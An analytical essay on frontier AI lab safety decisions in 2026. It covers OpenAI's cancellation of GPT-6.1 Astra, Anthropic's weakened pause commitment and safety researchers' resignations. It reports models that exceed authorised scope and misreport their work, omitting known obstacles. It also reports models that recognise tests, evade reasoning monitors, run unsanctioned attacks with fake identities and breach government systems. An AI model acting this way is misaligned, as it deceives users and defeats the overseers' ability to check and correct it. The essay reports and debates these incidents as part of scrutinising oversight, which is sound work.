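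On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) that people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether a model stays within the scope its user has authorised, and the other whether it reports honestly what it has done. Each fault makes the other harder to deal with, because a user who gets a false report has no reason to check whether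 the model exceeded its instructions.

The concern therefore came from internal safety testing, and the head of safety systems defended the decision in public. It is less clear who made the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI as a company. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, unless the board stepped in. Christiano had joined the Safety and Security Committee less than three weeks earlier, but that is not evidence that the committee intervened.

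Whoever made the decision had plenty of discretion. Deception and exceeding instructions are not among the capabilities the framework tracks, but they matter indirectly because OpenAI has to show that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause severe harm through its own misbehaviour. No score on either evaluation would have automatically barred GPT-6.1 from release. Management could have added a warning to the model's documentation and launched it.

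Instead, OpenAI scrapped its next model shortly before DevDay, its developer event, on 29 September. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He also considers the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its technology had become, but finds it hard to reconcile with signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

### What OpenAI released instead

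OpenAI planned to keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 for later versions of GPT-6, so the cancellation was more like a delay. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 extra days for the next Astra, depending on the date.

The delay produced a better model in some respects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But when reporting on their work, they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about, such as a missing file. OpenAI reduced these omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding tool. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1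 failed, so OpenAI evidently did not require the replacement to match GPT-6 Astra on every test of honest reporting.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is harsher. He credits OpenAI for disclosing that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. But he thinks that GPT-6 Astra was already badly misaligned, and that an equal alignment score from a more capable model means OpenAI is losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

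Models that can recognise tests are a problem for safety staff as well as for users. Safety staff influence launches mainly by showing managers test results. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result will look reassuring, and staff who still distrust the model will have to argue against their own results.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 for doing worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale and had serious faults of its own. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a cheaper model. But on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some, it used fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to know that it was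 in a simulation, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

### Safety staff, the breach or outside pressure

OpenAI attributed the August halt to the Hugging Face breach and to the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Safety staff can take some credit for that evidence, which came from tests under a framework that OpenAI had adopted sixteen months earlier, before it had a model near the Critical threshold. Without the tests or the published threshold, managers would have had less reason to slow down.

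The breach probably explains most of the rest. Before July, OpenAI monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not all training in which models used tools. Perhaps nobody had asked for wider monitoring, or managers had thought it too expensive. Within weeks of the breach, the company was paying for wider monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the breach also led OpenAI to reconsider its safety rules.

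Anthropic's conduct supports this reading. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The two companies have different leaders, boards and safety policies, yet both stopped training in the same summer after similar accidents. This suggests that the accidents are a more likely cause than the influence of either company's safety team.

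OpenAI had also lost senior safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, who headed safety systems before Jain, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team. The Superalignment team had struggled to get compute after it lost Sutskever's support. OpenAI slowed down in 2026 even though several experienced advocates of caution had left, so their personal standing is unlikely to have been decisive.

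Safety staff have a stronger claim to credit for the cancellation of GPT-6.1. Customers had not used the model, so an accident outside the company could not have revealed its faults. If nobody had tested it for deception, OpenAI would presumably have launched it in October as planned.

But the results came when managers had unusually good reasons to act on them. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reports that OpenAI was apologising that same week for its response to breaches of Australian government systems by its AI. Its agents had accessed medical data, and Jackson writes that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. AI companies had also just signed the accord with Trump on internal controls. If OpenAI had launched the model in October, it would have been selling a model it knew to be worse at respecting limits, just after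 its agents had ignored some. If that model had then broken into somebody's systems, the test results would have been powerful evidence in a lawsuit.

OpenAI did not mention liability among its reasons for the August halt, but a company would be unlikely to publicize that motive. No regulator has claimed to have ordered OpenAI to halt training or cancel the launch. Outside pressure more likely worked by making managers expect trouble if they ignored a warning.

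A made-up example shows how the tests and the pressure could work together. Suppose OpenAI would certainly have launched GPT-6.1 if there had been no safety tests. Bad test results might have raised the chance of cancellation to 10 per cent if there had been no recent breaches, and to 80 per cent if there had. The safety team's leverage would then be 10 percentage points in an ordinary year and 80 after a breach, though the team did the same work and had the same formal powers in both cases.

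OpenAI has since brought in outsiders who may find faults that its own staff miss or play down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first organisations to work on site. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings. Outside assessors don't depend on OpenAI's managers for promotion, which makes a bad result harder to suppress, but the company still decides how to respond.

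Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause. She argued that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than pause for a fixed period. Axios cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last. Altman and Brockman seem to share the concern about competition. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they want developers to adopt common limits because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to the others. They have not yet proposed where the first limit should be or how a company would show it is ready to pass it.

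## Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models, and what followed

Before they started the company, Anthropic's founders faced the problem that Altman and Brockman describe, in which a cautious developer loses ground to the others. Several of them had held senior jobs at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). They left OpenAI and started a competitor to build the same kind of model, arguing that the world would be safer with such a company than without it.

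Someone considering a job in a government project could reason the same way, that the project will go ahead regardless, that the models that matter will be inside it, and that a careful insider can change how it handles them. Anthropic has tested this reasoning for almost six years, but its founders control the company, and a recruit would not control a government project.

### The case for building

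The founders' argument starts from a forecast of rapid AI progress. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic reported that the compute behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. Members of the founding team had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with more compute and data. Anthropic guessed that the compute for the largest models would grow about a thousandfold over the next five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. It wrote that it might have preferred slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected.

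It then argued that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some dangers, such as skilled deception, might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against a written list of principles. Researchers also have to see how their results change as models grow, and if large models prove very dangerous, only experiments on them will show it. Anthropic did not think renting a competitor's model would be enough, because studying a model's internals or retraining it requires fuller access than customers get.

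The founders also expected to influence the rest of the industry. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and his main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is recruitment. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Anthropic also hopes that competitors will adopt its published safety methods and that its risk reports will help the public oversee the industry.

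Amodei concludes that a company run like this could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. This is a claim about the leverage of a whole company instead of a team. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off a balancing act.

In his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it barely mentioned incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all gain enormously from going faster, and Anthropic did not explain why they would resist. It also did not explain in 2023 why other companies would take notice of its safety work, though Amodei's account of recruitment partly does.

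### Whether powerful AI was coming anyway

The forecast has held up well. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

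The founders' argument that powerful AI was "coming anyway" works, though, only if other people would have built it about as soon, and the founders had done a good deal to make that true. The team that worked out the scaling laws also led the training of GPT-3, and both gave other developers reasons to build bigger models. OpenAI and Google would probably have carried on without the founders, so there is a strong case that powerful AI would still have arrived, but a weaker one that it would have arrived as soon. The timing matters because an extra year or two of alignment research could, as Amodei himself now thinks, greatly reduce the risk.

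### Research that needed a frontier model

Some of Anthropic's early research did not need a frontier model. Its staff had studied small models and found a mechanism behind much of language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. They also planned to study deception by training it into models too small to be dangerous. A university with a modest budget could have attempted either project.

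Frontier access was more useful for finding out how the newest systems fail. In 2026, OpenAI's staff discovered new kinds of failure only once they were using a model that could work on one problem for a long time. Access also saves time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but by the time such studies finish, the company already has more powerful models. Outsiders who had to wait for a public release would be even further behind.

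Amodei's more recent argument is hard to reconcile with the one from 2023. In his September essay, he wrote that a pause made little sense back then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". If he is right, access to the frontier in 2023 was worth less to alignment research than Anthropic claimed at the time. One could defend the claim by treating the early years as preparation, since a company can't reach the frontier on the day that models become worth studying. But on that account, Anthropic added to the competition for years before it got the main benefit.

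Outside specialists can now also get close access to frontier models without building them. In September Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and it has since begun working with some. They check the company's safety practices and help assess its models and training methods. They are only a partial substitute for an in-house team, because a company has to give them access and they do not choose its research.

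### What other companies copied

Anthropic's best evidence for the Race to the Top is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the policy's third version. Some companies also introduced filters similar to Anthropic's to block bioweapons questions. Laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks.

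Anthropic published its framework first, and the later ones shared its central idea of testing for dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to the results. Anthropic probably deserves credit for the form the later frameworks took and some credit for how quickly they appeared. The order of events does not prove that the other companies copied Anthropic, however. The British government was asking AI companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and OpenAI already had staff working on catastrophic risks.

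Embedded evaluators spread even faster. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September 2026, the White House accord recommended similar steps later that month, and OpenAI named its first on-site assessors in November. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it. His call was well timed, because the Hugging Face breach had alarmed all of these companies.

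Competitors can also copy a company that weakens its commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes nine complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, along with Amodei's reply. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules for models used only inside the company. He also objected to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the compliance framework, saying the company needed flexibility.

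### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it. In Anthropic's first years, its net effect could have been to speed the field up or to slow it down, because the founders had taken their expertise away from OpenAI and kept their first model off the market.

The later evidence points more clearly towards acceleration. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only second-best models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business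 and predated his call for a slowdown. His reply answers a charge of hypocrisy, but spending on this scale still pressures competitors to match it.

Anthropic's filing for its share offering suggests that the pressure will continue. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and it says it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers those practices far from adequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its competitors without being ahead of them.

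Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He supposes that things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60 per cent if another company does, in which case Anthropic would be making a bad bet by stopping alone.

If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, his figures imply that its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 per cent to about 67. But if its participation also makes everyone hurry, and hurrying lowers that chance by more than 7 points whoever wins, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic has very probably made the race faster since 2024, and its case depends on having made the participants safer by enough to outweigh that.

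### The promise to pause

The RSP began as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood the dangers better.

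PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of these rules, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. A promise like this can help safety staff every day, even if the company never pauses, because staff who need engineers to build a safeguard can say that the next model depends on it. Anthropic reports that the policy worked this way. To meet level 3, its staff developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers, and the company put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025.

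But safety staff did not have the final say. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, Amodei and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also a co-founder, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic could rewrite a rule that became inconvenient, because the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members.

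It did so more than once, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). The first version required tests every three months. After one round finished three days late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, when the level 3 safeguards took effect, it changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. These changes were small, but they made the policy easier to meet.

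Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet and describe the old rule as a commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces the pause commitment with published safety goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding and grades itself on. Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts review in some circumstances.

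In April the company added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which would have been true without any policy. The old rule was useful to safety staff because it specified when the company could not continue. Anthropic also gave employees more ways to report possible violations of the RSP, but the policy now has fewer binding promises to violate.

Anthropic said it made the change partly because it is hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic had hoped to use the thresholds to persuade others to act, but this uncertainty prevented that. The company also said that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

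Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A state project would get that help much more easily. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

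An Anthropic employee defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, the employee wrote, though readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic staff had not described the policy as conditional on what competitors did, and that its text had presented the policy as unconditional. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

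The employee seems to be right about the wording, and the critic seems to be right about how people had reasonably understood it. The timing also supports the critics somewhat. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It therefore withdrew the promise as keeping it was becoming more likely to require a sacrifice. Since then, OpenAI has had the firmer written rule in its promise about Critical models, although it did not follow that rule exactly with Astra.

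### What restraint has cost

Anthropic's first decision to hold back a model may have been its most expensive, though nobody can know how well an earlier Claude would have sold. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and won the public attention that Anthropic might otherwise have had. The launch also started the public race, so the benefit of holding Claude back was brief. Anthropic began selling access in 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

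In 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, a more capable model. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei counts this among the decisions that helped safety and cost the company money, along with strict biological filters, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of these decisions. An outsider can't easily tell how much of a delay is due to caution.

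On 30 November 2026 Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary safety measures in an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had already paused model launches. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

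Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, giving up six weeks would halve its lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the measures would gain for everyone else. Lifland (2026) gives its median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. The table also includes the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

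| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
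| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The figure is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company can use any better methods its researchers have found by the time the training run starts in January. The 14-day wait has more effect because it would apply to every new frontier model, although researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

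A six-week delay can therefore be a real sacrifice for Anthropic while giving the world only a few extra days. But the estimate covers only time. If the company uses the delay to prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights, that might be worth much more than three days.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the sacrifice was real, asking whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that a false claim this public would provoke a whistleblower. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the essay to improve relations with regulators, but they do not seem to have thought that a six-week delay would ruin the company's position.

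Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, which he already thought inadequate. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the offered speed from 50 to 85. Lifland would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiating a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic has promised a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

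### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's investors could not have prevented the training delay. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company went public in November 2026 with five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company, so all the other shareholders together cannot outvote them.

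The trust could in principle choose directors who would stop Amodei from training a model, but Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and the trust would then run Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

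The trust's role in the RSP is also modest. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These provisions help trustees discover a problem but do not let them veto training or release.

The founders therefore decide how much safety matters at Anthropic. No shareholder can force them to start a training run they want to delay. Safety staff influence decisions mainly by persuading the founders, which is probably easier than persuading most executives. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, and many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. But the founders dropped the promise to pause, and safety staff had no vote to stop them. Two researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, resigned in 2026 with public warnings.

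The government can overrule the founders in turn. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh.

At best, a safety researcher in a state project would be in the same position as Anthropic's staff. The project's director might be as worried about AI as Amodei is, and the researcher might be good at persuading the director. But the director would answer to officials who want the project to succeed and who could replace the director for delaying it. Anthropic's founders can accept a six-week delay because nobody at the company can dismiss them for it.

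## Quitting, warning and being dismissed

Anthropic's founders can dismiss anyone else at the company, but employees who lose an argument about safety can still threaten to resign or raise the issue outside the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff won almost everything they asked for by threatening to quit. Safety researchers have since left OpenAI and Anthropic one after another, often with public warnings, and have won much less.

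### When a threat to quit works

Managers give in to a threat to quit if losing the employees would be worse than granting their demand. Losing them is worse when they are hard to replace and when colleagues will follow them. The employees also need other prospects, or managers will not take the threat seriously.

Suppose, to make up some numbers, that postponing a launch would cost a company $50 million, replacing one researcher would cost $5 million, and managers think that anyone who threatens to leave has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The expected loss from one researcher's threat is $2.5 million, far too little to justify postponing the launch. If 21 researchers make the threat together, the expected loss is $52.5 million, and it is cheaper to postpone. If the same 21 people made their threats one at a time over a year, no single threat would be enough. And if managers think they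 can do without a safety team, they expect to lose nothing when its members leave, so even a threat from the whole team would not persuade them to postpone.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it, though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

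Conditions strongly favoured the staff. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly its whole workforce, and Microsoft had the chips and the legal rights to OpenAI's technology that they would need to continue their work. Many also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and might have fallen through if the company collapsed. Their main demand, Altman's return as chief executive, was easy for anyone to check. The staff used this power to defeat the board, the only body that could overrule Altman on safety.

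### Why safety staff could not do the same in 2024

When OpenAI closed Superalignment six months later, the team had about 25 members, and the company could keep selling ChatGPT without any of them. Losing them would hurt its reputation and recruitment. But managers who had kept refusing the team's requests for chips were unlikely to think they had to keep it.

The researchers also left separately. Kokotajlo went in April 2024, Sutskever and Leike in May and Schulman in August, so OpenAI never had to choose between keeping a decision and keeping the whole group. Anthropic was hiring, but an offer from Anthropic gives little bargaining power to a researcher who would rather work there, because managers gain nothing by giving way to someone who will leave anyway. Microsoft's offer in 2023, by contrast, was a fallback for people who wanted to stay at OpenAI.

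Safety staff would also have found it harder to say what they wanted. A board can quickly reinstate a chief executive, but if staff ask for safety to have a higher priority, managers can agree and carry on as before. New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to a summary of the interviews by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to people and saying they agreed, and then did nothing. Superalignment's members could have demanded something more definite, such as a reserved cluster of chips, but there is no public sign that they did so as a group.

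Staff have since tried a milder kind of collective pressure. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. The petition had more than half as many signatures as the 2023 letter, but OpenAI now employs several thousand people. Signing a petition is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so managers learn less from it about who would actually leave.

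### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Staff had a financial reason to support the revolt of 2023, because they stood to lose a chance to sell shares if Altman stayed away. In 2024 financial pressure discouraged people from leaving and then criticising the company. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. When people left, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and to keep the agreement secret. OpenAI's documents let it cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused, or exclude them from the sales where staff could turn their equity into cash.

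Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). On 17 May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned, the news site Vox published the terms. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

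OpenAI dropped the agreements after Kokotajlo objected to them, which is the clearest change that a departing safety researcher has brought about at a frontier company. He needed help from the press and from the embarrassment of two famous resignations in the same week. OpenAI lost little by giving up a way of silencing people, and it did not have to change its plans for any model.

Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked the companies for four things:

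- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that tolerates open criticism
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most demanding because a company that granted it would have to let employees judge when its procedures had failed, and trust them not to reveal trade secrets or anything that would help a thief.

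### What public departures changed

Kokotajlo has influenced public debate more than he has influenced OpenAI. He founded the AI Futures Project, which later estimated how little time Anthropic's training delay would gain, and its scenario *AI 2027* found readers well outside the field. His dispute also reached Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman in 2024 about allegedly illegal nondisclosure agreements, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. The following year Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons' office, gives the companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill.

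Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he made no specific accusation against Anthropic. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported several public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, so his letter got some attention. It had no visible effect on Anthropic. About two weeks later the company withdrew its promise to pause, a revision that must have been well advanced when the letter appeared. A general warning also gives managers and legislators nothing specific to fix.

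Jacob Coxon had far more effect on public debate in September 2026, although he had never worked on a safety team. He spent three years pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in May because he thought it was more cautious. According to Huxiu, a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year made up his mind. Some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time. On 8 September he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

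Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent over the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system more capable than people would obey them. Hubinger's agreement made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as an isolated or disgruntled employee.

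Over the next three weeks, Coxon's resignation went viral and Amodei then called for a slower pace of development (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Altman agreed the same day. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the accord with Trump followed within days. Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier in the month.

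Coxon probably deserves only a small part of the credit for what the companies did. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, and he may well have been working on it for longer. Anthropic had disclosed another hacking incident in the meantime, and OpenAI had already halted some training in August without Coxon's help. But newspapers could quote Coxon about the summer's frightening events, which may have made it easier for executives to announce a slowdown they were already considering.

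The resignation did not quickly lead to new law. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to respond strongly to the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The groups' letter listed whistleblower protection with other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", not among its minimum demands.

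David Robinson knew more than Coxon about how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe. In three and a half years there, he led work on the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with enough backup systems that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He does not think new rules and laws would be enough. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's problem was its culture.

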